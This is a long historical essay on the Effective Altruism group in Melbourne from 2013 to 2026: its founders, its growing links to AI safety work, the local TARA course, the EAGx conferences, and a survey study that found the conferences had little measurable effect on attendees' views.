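# Effective altruism in Melbourne and its interest in AI safety, 2013 to 2026

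## How the Melbourne group began and met the question of AI risk, 2013 to 2015

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and research field whose members try to find the most effective ways to help others and act on what they find. Some give a fixed share of their income to charities with good evidence behind them, while others choose a career for the good it might do. Effective Altruism Melbourne, the volunteer-run group in Melbourne, Australia, describes the idea to newcomers as a combination of heart and head, meaning concern for others and checking that the help works. The group has 1,822 members and 228 past events on the events site Meetup, where anyone who has clicked to join counts as a member.

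People in EA use the term "cause area" for a broad problem to work on or fund, such as global poverty, animal welfare or AI risk. They compare cause areas by how much is at stake, how little others are already doing, and how far extra effort would get. *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how that comparison changed the organisation's priorities. 80,000 Hours started with global health, then looked at factory farming, which it estimates affects around a trillion animals a year and gets a thousandth of the funding. Its staff then turned to future generations, who can neither vote nor buy anything, and so to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's future. They judged that climate change, though extremely damaging, was unlikely to end civilisation, so they looked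 at other dangers, including engineered pandemics.

AI belongs on the same list if machines might one day escape human control. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* starts from the prospect that AI will outperform people at many or all economically valuable tasks, possibly within a decade. Such AI could help with problems nobody can solve now, but it could also leave humanity without control over its own future, perhaps permanently. AI safety is the engineering and policy work of preventing serious harm from advanced AI. Alignment is the technical part concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The subject has become so prominent in the movement that 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026), a student feature on the University of Pennsylvania's EA club, takes the wish to save humanity from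 AI as its main theme.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an international organisation, runs the EA Global conferences. Melbourne hosted one in 2015. The city's later conferences have been EAGx events, which local organisers run with CEA's support.

### From Giving What We Can to EA Melbourne

In June 2013 Ryan Carey, a young Melbourne doctor, got an email from Giving What We Can, an organisation whose members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Another Melbourne doctor, Rangi de Silva, had written to its managers about starting something locally. Carey and Brayden McLean put together a small founding team that included a member of the Monash Philosophy Society, a mindfulness teacher and a software developer. They met in a city café on 30 June. Nearly everything known about the next six months comes from a review that McLean and Carey wrote after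 handing the group over. It candidly lists things that worked badly, but it is still the founders' view of their own project.

They set five goals, none of which named a particular cause. They wanted to build a larger "rational altruistic" social circle in Melbourne, spread knowledge of EA, improve discussion of what works, find people to collaborate with, and encourage members to travel to the movement's hubs in San Francisco and Oxford.

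Their first event, at a bar called Shebeen on 12 July, drew 15 to 20 people, mostly in their twenties. In August, Carey spoke at the Global Ideas Forum, a global health conference, where William MacAskill, a co-founder of Giving What We Can, also spoke, by Skype. Carey and McLean gave a 15-minute talk to a class of 30 at Powershift, a summit for young climate activists. The class listened politely but showed much less interest than the global health audience had. That month the group also handed out leaflets at talks by Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose arguments about the duty to help people in poverty inspired much of the movement. Singer came to one of the group's dinners before speaking to an audience of 500 at the Melbourne Writers Festival.

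The group ran these activities under or alongside the name Giving What We Can Melbourne, which didn't suit it well. Only a couple of participants had pledged a tenth of their income, and nobody had signed the pledge because of the group's work. Interest in poverty was mixed. Members seemed keener on choosing careers and on research than on donating, and they identified more with effective altruism in general than with one organisation within it. McLean, Carey and Helen Toner, who by then was helping to run the group, provisionally decided to continue as Effective Altruism Melbourne, and ran no further events under the old name.

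The group had been organised around a pledge to give, but found that its members did not want to pledge, so it took a name that left the choice of cause open. McLean and Carey's reasons for the change do not show that the group was moving from poverty towards AI. Practical work on poverty continued. Ben Toner, another member, spent months investigating whether the Against Malaria Foundation, which had twice failed to get tax-deductible status in Australia, could get it later.

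### LessWrong and the first visitors

The founders' record of how they recruited people is better evidence of where an interest in AI could have come from. Leaflets at Singer's lectures brought in only a few people, even when they advertised a dinner on the same day. A mailing list of about a hundred addresses apparently brought in nobody. Around five people at each event had found the group through Meetup.com, about half of them new each time. But most of the effective members were friends, acquaintances and family, and people who found the group through Meetup were about a fifth as likely to attend as people who came through someone they knew.

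The group grew mostly out of its founders' own circle, and much of that circle read LessWrong, an online forum about clear thinking. LessWrong's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had been writing about the dangers of advanced AI for years. About half of the people at the Shebeen meeting already knew the organisers from LessWrong or from the founders' café meeting. While starting the EA group, McLean and Carey were also promoting the local LessWrong chapter, which by their count grew from 20 people to 50. They thought that each group had helped the other grow. They also estimated that attendance at the two groups overlapped by more than half, which made it difficult for them to say which group had achieved what.

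Eleven members of one group or the other signed up for four-day workshops in February 2014 with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian nonprofit that teaches reasoning and decision-making techniques. Two of the eleven had first found the community through Meetup. Eleven was a lot for a group whose events drew around 20 people, and by contrast there were no new giving pledges.

In January 2014 the founders handed the group to Helen Toner and Ruben Bloom, because Carey was to spend all of that year overseas and McLean three months in the San Francisco Bay Area. The new organisers started a monthly lunch, for which Toner planned to collect important papers and blog posts, and filled a lecture hall for two speakers from CFAR. They also hosted Katja Grace, who later led the forecasting project AI Impacts, and Paul Christiano, who later led alignment research at OpenAI.

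These two visits are the earliest firm link between the Melbourne group and AI risk research, but the link is thin. McLean and Carey call the visitors "effective altruist researchers" and do not record what either of them talked about. Their review never mentions AI or existential risk, and it lists the interests of newcomers from Meetup as animal welfare, global poverty and social entrepreneurship. Many members read LessWrong, so some had probably discussed AI over dinner, but in early 2014 the organisers did not see it as part of the group's purpose.

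### What the organisers did next

Carey moved into AI safety within a few years. According to *Ryan Carey CV*, he finished his medical degree at Monash University in 2012 and took a master's in bioinformatics at Imperial College London in 2014–15. In 2016 he joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that works on alignment, as an assistant research fellow. He later interned at OpenAI and DeepMind, and from 2019 to 2022 he led the AI safety team at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. There he used diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an AI system would have an incentive to influence, and so whether a system that performed perfectly by its own measure would also behave safely. He told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, that the chances of human-level AI within a few decades were "high enough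 to be concerning". He is now a research manager at MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. MATS also credits him with founding the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

Toner went into policy. She has degrees from the University of Melbourne and worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy, a large funder in the movement, before studying Chinese AI in Beijing, according to *Helen Toner*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington. She has been at CSET since its founding in 2019. It made her interim head in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director*, and she is now its executive director. She also sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, and she testified before the US Senate's judiciary committee in April 2026.

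McLean, the group's founder, very probably went on to work at Anthropic, the AI company, though the match rests on his name and background. The Org's page *Brayden McLean* describes a technical program manager who has worked there since January 2023, after several years at the driverless-car firm Cruise. The manager went to school in Melbourne and has two degrees from the University of Melbourne. A Brayden McLean also co-wrote Anthropic's interpretability paper *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which broke down the internal activity of a small language model into features that people can understand. Bloom's later work is harder to document.

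None of this shows that the Melbourne group caused anyone's career. People who start such a group are already unusually interested in what it discusses, and these people were reading LessWrong before the group existed. A fair test would also require knowing what the other regulars went on to do. McLean and Carey were cautious about how much they credited to the group. They said it was responsible for one trip, a visit to Oxford by a member called Brenton Mayer, and thought it possible but not probable that another member would have decided to give away a tenth of his income without them. They said the core members thought their own plans had improved, "although this is hard to prove".

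Encouraging people to visit the Bay Area, where much of the small AI safety field then worked, was one of the group's stated goals and perhaps the most plausible way it could have mattered. Carey, McLean and Toner all visited or planned to stay there, though McLean and Carey do not say that any of the three would have stayed at home without the group.

### EA Global Melbourne, August 2015

By 2015 the movement was large enough to split its annual summit into three conferences. The organisers' announcement, *Save the date for EA Global in August*, placed them in San Francisco Bay, Melbourne and Oxford, with Melbourne's on 14–16 August. Each was planned to have "a few hundred spots", but it is unclear how many people came to Melbourne. Some came from other cities. A founder of the new Canberra group wrote in the EA Forum's *2015 Summer Welcome Thread* that he would be going. He had found EA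 through GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and then become more involved through LessWrong.

The programme included Singer's talk on effective philanthropy, *The Most Good You Should Do*, and a talk by Sam Deere of Giving What We Can about donating to fight global poverty. In *Repugnant Interventions*, Hilary Greaves discussed which causes deserve priority. Niel Bowerman, then assistant director of the Future of Humanity Institute, spoke about two possible existential risks, pandemics and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), and about the "astronomical stakes" for humanity's future.

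That phrase belongs to an argument that Wiblin, in *Making sense of long term indirect effects*, credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If humanity survives, the people still to be born could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and extinction would prevent all of those lives as well as ending the present ones. If N future lives depend on survival, and a project lowers the chance of extinction by a small amount d, the project saves d × N lives on average. If N is a hundred trillion and d is one in a million, that is a hundred million lives, far more than most charities could hope to save. The conclusion depends on a few disputed premises, above all that a life in the distant future counts as much as one now. Bowerman's talk came out without a transcript, so it is hard to say how he defended these premises or how he weighed pandemics against AI.

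Singer's doubt, voiced a few months earlier, was about d. The journalist Dylan Matthews had asked him which existential risk worried him most, and a reader posted the answer in the EA Forum's *June Open Thread*. The exchange is undated, but Matthews refers to Singer's latest book, which a blog post of 1 May 2015, *Peter Singer* (2015), identifies as *The Most Good You Can Do*. The interview therefore dates from about the first half of 2015. Singer was content with work on asteroids because he could see the steps, which were to find the ones on a collision path and then work out how to deflect them. He found bioterrorism harder. With a takeover by AI, he said, it was "very hard to see exactly, at this stage, anyway, what you could do" to reduce the risk, and he added, "I don't know."

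This is a good objection to the argument as it stands. If nobody can say what would lower the risk, there is no reason to put any particular number on d, and the multiplication gives no guidance, however large N is. The natural reply is that the useful work is then to find out what would lower the risk, as research like Carey's later work on incentives tries to do. Singer's "at this stage" allows for this reply. But the reply does not settle whether such research was a better use of money in 2015 than malaria nets, which already had good evidence behind them.

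Singer does not seem to have changed his mind much in the following years, though his emphasis shifted. Oxford Political Review's *Is AI safety rather speculative long termism* (2019) quotes him calling the chances of such disasters "relatively small" and finding it difficult to weigh them against "a high probability that we can help concrete people". The article disputes the first point, citing a survey by Bostrom of leading AI researchers. But a survey about when powerful AI might arrive, or how dangerous it might be, does not answer Singer's question of 2015, since a risk can be large and still have no known remedy. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed*, his concern was persuasion, and he suspected that far fewer people would respond to appeals about existential risk than to appeals about poverty or animal suffering.

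Singer's later column, *The Hinge of History*, comes closest to a compromise. Singer accepts that people should take steps against extinction, but wants them to favour steps that also benefit people alive now or soon to be born. He argues that helping people out of poverty and into education is about as likely as almost anything else to push history in a good direction, and is worth doing even if the present turns out not to be a critical moment. The EA Forum member who shared the column was surprised to read this from Singer, and thought it extremely unlikely that work on global poverty could reduce existential risk as much as work aimed at it directly.

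## City groups, university clubs and career programmes, 2016 to 2026

By early 2020, EA Melbourne was running two socials a month, one at a cheap vegetarian or vegan restaurant in the city centre and one at a public event organised by others. A discussion group met in Fitzroy, an inner suburb, on the third Saturday of each month, and a larger event took place about every second month. The organisers told newcomers that events were often about philosophy, science, economics or rationality, and that people might enjoy them even if they had no particular interest in doing good. The group had no regular meeting on AI, though the subject could have come up under any of those topics.

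EA Melbourne is still a general group, though the number of other groups around it has changed. An elected committee of volunteers runs socials, book clubs, talks and workshops. The group introduces effective altruism through the movement's work on global health, animals and "our future", without singling out AI.

### Effective Altruism Australia

Effective Altruism Australia (EAA), the national organisation, solved the tax problem that Ben Toner had been looking into by taking tax-deductible donations and passing them on to the charities that GiveWell rates most highly. According to Giving What We Can's *Effective Altruism Australia*, it passed on more than A$5 million in 2021–22. In a submission to the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, EAA put its grants since 2017 at almost $20 million. The year it began is less certain. Its mission statement,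 in Benevity's *Effective Altruism Australia Ltd*, is about relieving "poverty, distress and suffering". A sister charity for climate donations followed in 2022, according to GiveRadar's *Effective Altruism Australia Environment Ltd*.

Grace Adams, chief executive of Effective Altruism Australia since July 2025, writes that the organisation would probably raise money for other causes if donations to them were tax-deductible in Australia. Its accounts therefore reflect tax law at least as much as its supporters' preferences among causes.

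EAA also has a national community team, which supports local groups and the Australian conference. EAA has a Melbourne postcode but has advertised a community job as work from home, so its presence in the city comes mostly from its people. Adams used to run a giving group in Melbourne. Elliot Teperman, the head of community, was looking for useful work in the city when someone at a Peter Singer event in 2015 mentioned an EA conference a few weeks away, very likely EA Global Melbourne. He went on a whim. He says in *Elliot Teperman* that his career and his whole social circle would have been completely different without effective altruism. The 2015 conference probably did help to change his career, which moved towards animals, and he now divides his working time equally between EAA and farm animal advocacy.

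### AI Safety Melbourne

Melbourne got a dedicated AI safety group through a regional organisation, AI Safety Australia & New Zealand (AIS ANZ). Chris Leong and Yanni Kyriacos founded AIS ANZ in 2021 or 2022 (Kyriacos gives both years) and at first spent less than ten hours a week on it between them. Kyriacos wrote in *AI Safety*, a March 2025 funding proposal, that during this early period they tried more than 15 kinds of event, led at least three introductory courses and launched chapters in Brisbane and Melbourne.

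AI Safety Melbourne lists Leong as its organiser. It started with a dinner at Gopals, a restaurant on Swanston Street, where the host had funding to pay for everyone's meal. In *AI Safety Melbourne Launch*, Watkins invited anyone interested, whether or not they had experience in the field or planned a career in it. The invitation is undated, but the group was active by mid-2023. It has since offered dinners, talks, discussions and hackathons, and helped people write submissions to government.

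A session at the University of Melbourne in mid-2023 illustrates how the submissions worked. The federal government had asked for comments on a discussion paper about responsible AI, and the organisers thought the paper ignored catastrophic risks from future systems. After a short talk by Alexander Saeri of Good Ancestors Policy, an Australian advocacy organisation, participants chose from several sample answers to each of the government's questions, pasted in the ones they agreed with and rewrote them if they wished. The samples made it easy to take part, but they also made the number of submissions a poor measure of how many people had thought about the questions for themselves.

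At one of the more technical talks, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts explained developmental interpretability, which uses a branch of statistics to track how new abilities appear in a neural network during training. He had written his master's thesis with the Melbourne Deep Learning Group, which was developing the approach. He also led a weekly AI safety discussion group, and Daniel Murfet of the Deep Learning Group led another on the mathematics.

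Kyriacos went full-time in May 2024 with money from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within EA, and regular meetups followed. dual-salmon announced AIS ANZ's "first Melbourne meetup", on 27 August 2024 at the Clyde Hotel, in *Melbourne, Australia*, a post on the Discord server of the campaign group PauseAI. Adam Ford and Hoa Do were to host a meetup on the last Tuesday of every month. Melbourne already had a chapter, so "first" may mean that the chapter had gone quiet or that AIS ANZ hadn't run this sort of evening there before.

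By Kyriacos's count, the meetups in six cities drew more than 350 different people over nine months. The target for each city was ten people a month, fewer than came to the EA group's first night at Shebeen in 2013. Kyriacos warned that AIS ANZ would have to go back to relying on volunteers without another US$121,070. It survived in some form, since its *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* advertises a two-day meeting in Christchurch.

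### The university clubs

Like the city group, the Effective Altruism club at the University of Melbourne covers a range of causes. On its student union page, UMSU's *Effective Altruism*, the club promises to consider all causes before choosing where to act, and lists global poverty, climate change, existential risks and animal suffering as popular ones. Its main course, the eight-week Scholars Program, introduces students to ways of using their careers and other resources to improve the world. The 2026 round ran from late July to October. For UMSU's *Effective Altruism Presentation Night* (2026), members prepared talks on veganism, overlaps between cause areas, and Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines often struggle with things people find easy.

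The university's Responsible AI Development club (RAID) was active by October 2023. It has a page on the EA Forum, but its aims are broader and more practical than AI safety. According to UMSU's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development*, it teaches students with no experience to build AI tools for fields such as medicine and law, forms project teams, and prepares members for competitions. It also runs debates on responsible use and tries to bring together people who understand the technology and people who understand the ethics, but its stated concerns do not include human extinction. In May 2024, RAID and DSCubed, another student society at the university, held a two-hour panel on careers in AI safety. RAID was still holding general meetings in August 2025, according to UMSU's *RAID AGM 2025* (2025).

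The EA club had links to people promoting AI policy, and on 8 May 2025 it held a letter-writing workshop with RAID, whose students were curious about AI. Greg Sadler, a former public servant who runs Good Ancestors Policy, joined by video to describe the state of AI safety policy in Australia and give tips on writing to politicians, according to UMSU's *AI Safety Political Advocacy* (2025). Sadler had also co-founded Australians for AI Safety. Its campaign for that month's federal election asked the next government for an AI safety institute and a law with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI (Good Ancestors, *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*).

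It is unclear how much such letters achieve. As a test, Kyriacos once emailed 21 Australian politicians and got meetings with four of them. That is a decent rate for a stranger, though a meeting may not lead to a change in the law.

Monash University's club came later. A first-year science student had written *Beginning an EA club/society at Monash University, Australia* after being shocked to find that there wasn't one. The club held its founding vote on 15 May 2023, having told students that it needed at least 20 people from the Clayton campus to attend. It regularly runs socials with guest speakers and a Scholars Programme on EA in general. AI safety courses at Melbourne's other universities are harder to trace.

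### TARA and the path into research

The best-documented course in the city is the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), which AIS ANZ first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. It was for people who had finished an introductory course and wanted technical skills, but couldn't leave a job or family to train overseas. TARA took its material from ARENA, a five-week full-time course for alignment engineers, and spread part of that course over 14 Saturdays.

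TARA's *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where* describes the format. Each Saturday began with an hour's lecture. Participants then programmed in pairs, with a new partner every week and a teaching assistant online. Most weeks they also studied at home for about three and a half hours. They spent the last three weeks on a project, and one participant worked on removing knowledge of bioweapons from a language model. The organisers left out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, because there wasn't time. The 2026 course includes it, along with language model design and testing, and interpretability.

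The organisers chose 21 people from 46 applicants without interviews, and 19 finished. Each participant paid a A$150 bond, and those who finished got A$165 back. The course cost A$18,880, or about A$899 per participant, excluding the organisers' time, which they volunteered or covered from other grants. EA Melbourne, the city's general effective altruism group, had introduced the organisers to Bellroy, which lent them its Melbourne office for free.

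In *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, Kyriacos promised 25 participants, a completion rate of at least 80%, and more than half of participants in AI safety roles within a year. TARA had fewer than 25 participants, but its completion rate was 90%.

The third target is harder to judge. After six months, TARA reported that 29% had moved into AI safety roles and 29% had won further fellowships. After a year, 9 of the 15 graduates it had tracked (60%) had one or the other (Broeren 2026, *Zac Broeren's Quick takes*). But a fellowship is usually more training, which was not the target. The count also leaves out four graduates. The rate would be 47% (9 of 19) if none of them had found a role or fellowship, and 68% if all of them had.

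TARA's advertisement for the 2026 course is less accurate than the original report. It says that 94% of participants would recommend the course, but the report gives an average score of 9.43 out of 10, which is not the share of participants who would recommend it. The advertisement also says that 89% became more motivated to work in AI safety, whereas the report gives 15 out of 19, or 79%. The discrepancies are small and the course was plainly popular, but both favour TARA.

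It is unclear how much of this would have happened without TARA, which had no comparison group. People who give up 14 Saturdays for AI safety are probably trying to get into the field already. Participants put their average chance of finishing the ARENA material alone at about 42%. If that is right, TARA roughly doubled the number who finished it, though this is a guess about coursework and doesn't directly measure any effect on jobs. Ryan Kidd of MATS, who funded the first round and also advised AIS ANZ, worried when he made the grant that people with these skills might go on to make AI more powerful rather than safer.

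The course has grown since. Kyriacos, who now runs TARA separately, accepted about 75 people in six Asia-Pacific cities, including Melbourne, for the first round of 2026. Melbourne was one of twelve possible locations listed for the second round. The Sydney AI Safety Fellowship is a similar programme. Its organisers hoped to add a Melbourne cohort in early 2026 if enough people applied, but it is unclear whether they added one.

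Zac Broeren writes in *Zac Broeren* that he was president and education director of the University of Melbourne's EA club between 2022 and 2024, took the first TARA course, and is now TARA's technical program manager. For his TARA project, he examined and altered the internal workings of a model that plays chess.

### Did attention move to AI?

Surveying the Melbourne groups about their preferred causes every few years would be a better test than counting members, since people can join a Facebook group about AI without caring less about malaria. Kyriacos counted 294 people in AIS ANZ's Facebook group by the end of 2023, 478 in May 2024 and more than 700 by March 2025. The first increase came before AIS ANZ had a full-time organiser, so paid recruitment can't explain all of the growth. RAID's founders pointed to the sudden discussion of AI in business, government and the media as a wider cause.

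These figures cover two countries, so Melbourne's share may be modest. If the 350 people at the monthly meetups were spread evenly over the six cities, Melbourne had about 58. The local LessWrong chapter had nearly as many people at the start of 2014. Not all of them cared about AI, and several of the keenest went overseas, but the 58 could have come largely from the same circle.

The organisers came from EA circles, or close to them. Broeren ran an EA club before he ran TARA, and Sadler was secretary of EAA while he was building up Good Ancestors' policy work. So at the leadership level, the separate organisations seem to reflect an existing interest in AI safety. I would not say the same of the wider membership, because engineers who found a Saturday course, or students who joined RAID to build AI tools, may never have been involved in EA. Interest in AI safety very probably grew, at least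 across the region.

There is much less evidence that interest in AI safety grew at the expense of other causes, because some of those were also getting their own groups. On the EA Forum, AI Safety Melbourne has 16 past events and the Melbourne Alt Protein Project, which promotes alternatives to animal products, has 13. The name that the founders gave up is also back in use, by a new Giving What We Can group in Melbourne that meets once a quarter to talk about giving.

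## The Melbourne conferences up to 2023, and a test of whether they change minds

After EA Global came to Melbourne in 2015, the Australian conference became an EAGx event that moved between cities.

| Year | Conference | Host city |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | EA Global | Melbourne |
| 2016 | EAGxAustralia | Melbourne |
| 2017 | EAGxAustralia | Unclear |
| 2018 | EAGxAustralia | Unclear |
| 2019 | EAGxAustralia | Sydney |
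| 2020–21 | None | – |
| 2022 | EAGxAustralia | Canberra |
| 2023 | EAGxAustralia | Melbourne |
| 2024 | EAGxAustralasia | Unclear |
| 2025 | EAGxAustralasia | Melbourne |
| 2026 | EAGxAustralasia | Melbourne |

Fodor and Tidmarsh, who served on the 2023 committee, say the EAGx series began in 2016 and paused in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. The 2020 conference was apparently planned for Canberra, since PhilPeople lists a conference workshop at the Australian National University that September. The 2022 conference took place at the same university. Melbourne may have hosted more often than the table shows, depending on where the 2017, 2018 and 2024 events were held. The table's entries for 2025 and 2026 are based on the announcements *EAGxAustralasia 2025* (2025) and *EAGxAustralasia 2026*.

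*EAGxAustralia 2023* (2023) describes 2023 as the conference's seventh year, but it was only the sixth EAGx, so the organisers must be counting the 2015 EA Global. The same count makes 2026 the tenth, which fits the organisers' phrase for that year, "turning 10", though the phrase could also refer to the ten years since the first EAGx.

There is no clear record of an AI session at any Melbourne conference between 2016 and 2022. Singer was again the best-known speaker in 2016. Betteridge (2016), in *Effective Altruism Australia conference*, mentions indigenous health, animal rights and foreign aid policy, but her notice is only a few lines long and may have left out a session on AI.

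*EAGxAustralia 2022* (2022) advertised experts on AI safety, global health and poverty, animal welfare and climate change for the Canberra conference. James Fodor, who helped run the Melbourne conference a year later, gave a session called "Everything you wanted to know about AI but were afraid to ask". It was for people with little or no background who wanted to understand "what all the fuss is about", and covered basics such as neural networks and reinforcement learning. Bergman lists the recording in *EAG Talks*.

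### EAGxAustralia 2023

The conference returned to Melbourne on 22–24 September 2023, at the University of Melbourne. Fodor and Sarre, reporting for the organisers, said they accepted 317 of 361 applications. The conference drew 279 people, and 56 of them, or one in five, were invited speakers. On average, attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the event at 8.63 out of 10.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) judges EAGx events largely by how many new connections attendees make per dollar spent. Attendees in Melbourne reported an average of 7.31 new connections. If that average held for everyone who came, the conference produced about 2,040 connections. It cost about A$200,000 after adding travel grants and subtracting ticket sales, so each connection cost roughly A$98, or US$63. The average for EAGx conferences in 2022 was US$152.

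Melbourne's conference was cheap by this measure, but the measure excludes any unpaid work by organisers. According to *EAGxAustralasia 2025 retrospective*, 23 people spent 2,440 hours organising the 2023 event, which is more than an hour for every new connection. The count also depends on what attendees regard as a connection, and meeting a future employer counts the same as having a pleasant conversation over lunch.

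AI was one topic among several. Other recorded sessions dealt with climate change, alternative proteins and animal consciousness.

### Kidd and Fodor on existential risk

*Is AI an existential risk?* (2024) is a 56-minute debate between Ryan Kidd and Fodor. Kidd co-directs MATS, the AI safety training programme, and had earlier run the EA group at the University of Queensland for about three years. His speaker biography describes him as "deeply concerned about near-term x-risk" (existential risk). Fodor was a doctoral student with degrees in physics, economics and neuroscience, and his biography lists global poverty and animal welfare as the causes he cares about.

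The recording came with these biographies but no summary of the arguments, so it is hard to say how either of them made his case. In 2015 Singer had doubted whether anyone could reduce the risk. Kidd's work implies that he thinks the danger is serious and that research can lessen it, since he trains and funds people to do AI safety research.

In *Critique of Superintelligence*, Fodor broke Bostrom's argument into its premises and criticised them one by one. By 2025 he was arguing against a newer view, which had become common in EA, that human-level AI would arrive by about 2030. He concentrated on an argument by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who had estimated that AI's total research effort was growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They expected technological progress to speed up dramatically once AI's contribution rivalled the human one.

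Fodor thought the comparison unfair. The figure for AI includes faster computers and better software, while the figure for humans mostly reflects the number of researchers, even though their tools also improve every year. He also doubted that the growth would last, because investors would probably spend less on computing if the software stopped improving so quickly.

His other objections were about what AI systems could do. A model can score well on a test because the questions were in its training data, or because it relies on superficial patterns that fail when the questions change. The effects at work also looked small. A survey of 11 occupations in Denmark had found that language models changed earnings and hours by less than 1%. Fodor expected the real-world effects to develop over decades.

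Fodor knew of no case in which language models had significantly sped up scientific research, but that is no longer a reasonable description of mathematics or computer science. His point about tests still applies, and one of the two people he was criticising largely accepted it, replying that if AI makes a fifth of a researcher's work a thousand times faster, the researcher speeds up by only about 25%, because the other four-fifths take as long as before. The same person added, however, that progress could accelerate a great deal before AI outperformed people at everything, and that the original argument had not included a prediction that AI would do so by 2030.

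Most of this dispute is about timing. If Fodor is right, there is more time for the research that Kidd supports, but a slow arrival doesn't make powerful AI safe. Fodor would need a separate argument to show that it is safe, and his criticism of Bostrom is more relevant to that question than his doubts about 2030.

### The AI safety unconference

Forty-one people attended a separate AI safety meeting at the university just before the conference. Its organisers, who included people from AI Safety Melbourne and its parent organisation, wanted to reach people already travelling to Melbourne from elsewhere in Australia and New Zealand. The meeting almost certainly took place on Friday 22 September 2023, from 11 am to 4 pm, and EAGxAustralia opened that afternoon. The organisers later gave the date as Friday 22 October, but 22 October was a Sunday.

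The organisers decided to hold the conference only about six weeks beforehand. A student group arranged free rooms, and a supporter gave A$2,000, of which the organisers spent about A$1,850, nearly all on food. They catered for 60 people, about the number who had registered.

It was an unconference, so there was no programme when people arrived. Attendees proposed sessions by writing the titles on sticky notes, then put the notes on a whiteboard and grouped similar ideas. Volunteers offered to lead sessions that had no leader. Each person then had three votes, and the organisers scheduled the most popular sessions in four rooms, dropping any idea that had no leader or no votes.

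A debate on whether there should be a moratorium on AI development got the most votes, with nine. A session on human-like features of language models got seven. Three sessions got six each: one on how choices about alignment might shape society, one on developmental interpretability, and one on whether Australia and New Zealand mattered for AI safety.

Nine votes is not many in a room of 41, and voting to hear a debate doesn't mean supporting a moratorium. The 18 scheduled sessions received 69 votes in total, and by a rough count nearly half went to practical questions about the field and the attendees' place in it, such as how to get into research, raise money, build a local scene, and talk about risk "without sounding crazy". Two votes went to a session on the importance of moving to San Francisco, Washington or London, an option EA Melbourne's founders had encouraged people to explore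 ten years earlier.

The organisers collected no demographic data but noticed about eight men for every woman. Only 20 people answered the feedback survey, and between 75% and 90% of them agreed with statements that the event was respectful and inclusive. Most of the 20 were presumably men, so their answers are weak evidence of how the few women there felt about the event.

Attendees rated their likelihood of recommending the unconference at 7.75 out of 10 on average, lower than for EAGxAustralia. Some wanted more structure, more expert facilitation and a way to keep in touch afterwards. The organisers were pleased with the quality of the sessions, but found the scheduling chaotic and thought five hours was too short for the work involved. They hoped to hold a longer AI safety conference in Sydney or Melbourne in 2024.

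### The before-and-after study

Surveys like these ask people who have just enjoyed an event whether it was good for them. Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024), in *Case-control survey of EAGx attendees finds no behavioural or attitudinal changes*, used a more demanding test for the 2023 conference. They asked attendees about their recent behaviour and current views before the event and again about six months later, without asking how the conference had affected them. They also asked people who had not attended the same questions.

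The attendees answered the first survey in the weeks before the conference. The comparison group answered it in October and November 2023. Its members were recruited through the conference mailing list, EA Facebook groups and personal invitations, and included people who had been accepted to the conference but hadn't attended. The follow-up ran from March to May 2024. Everyone who finished got a custom sticker and could direct A$50 to an effective charity. About 42% of each group dropped out, leaving 38 attendees and 40 people in the comparison group.

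The survey used 20 numerical measures. Four covered how many EA events respondents had attended, how many people in EA they knew well enough to ask a favour, how much they had donated, and how important EA principles were in their lives. For another eight, respondents rated how much priority the movement should give to particular causes, including global poverty, animal welfare and AI risk, from 0 (not a priority, or not familiar enough to say) to 4 (top priority). The other eight recorded when respondents had last done things such as reading an EA book, volunteering or applying for a job at an EA organisation. A further question asked about their plans for improving the world, but the answers showed no consistent pattern.

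Fodor and Tidmarsh then compared the changes in the two groups, a method known as difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (attendees after − attendees before) − (others after − others before)

The estimate is zero if both groups change by the same amount, perhaps because the whole movement is growing or shrinking. It is positive if attendees gain more, or lose less, than non-attendees.

Neither group changed much, and the difference between their changes was not statistically significant on 19 of the 20 measures, including the priority given to AI risk.

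Donations were the exception. Attendees gave A$43 more in the six months before the follow-up than in the six months before the first survey, while the comparison group gave A$1,263 less. The difference, A$1,306 per person, is the estimated effect. Across 279 attendees, that would be about A$364,000, considerably more than the conference cost.

Fodor and Tidmarsh rightly didn't believe the apparent benefit was real. It comes almost entirely from a fall in the comparison group's average donation, which started at A$2,430. It is hard to see why missing a conference would make people halve their giving. A more likely explanation is the Australian tax year, which ends in June. Someone who gives once a year, in June, would have reported a large donation in the first survey and nothing in the second. Attendees seem to have been younger and had given less to begin with, so this would have affected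 them less. Without three large donors in the comparison group, the gap falls to A$341 and is no longer statistically significant.

### How much the null result rules out

The study was small. After it was published on the EA Forum, a commenter there used a calculator built by Willem Sleegers to estimate its statistical power, and put the chance of detecting a real difference of 0.2 points between the groups at about 23%. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 200 people in each group.

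A difference of 0.2 isn't trivial on these scales, since it could mean that one attendee in five moved AI risk up a level, for instance from moderate to high priority. Among 279 attendees, that would be about 56 people. Fodor and Tidmarsh say they can rule out effects larger than about 20% on most measures, which is probably consistent with the power estimate. If they mean 20% of the average score, and that average is around 2, the limit is 0.4 points, or twice the shift in the power estimate.

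So the conference probably didn't move AI risk up by half a level or more for the average attendee, at least among the sort of people who answered, though it may well have moved it by less. If Kidd persuaded one attendee and Fodor persuaded another, the two changes could also cancel out in the average.

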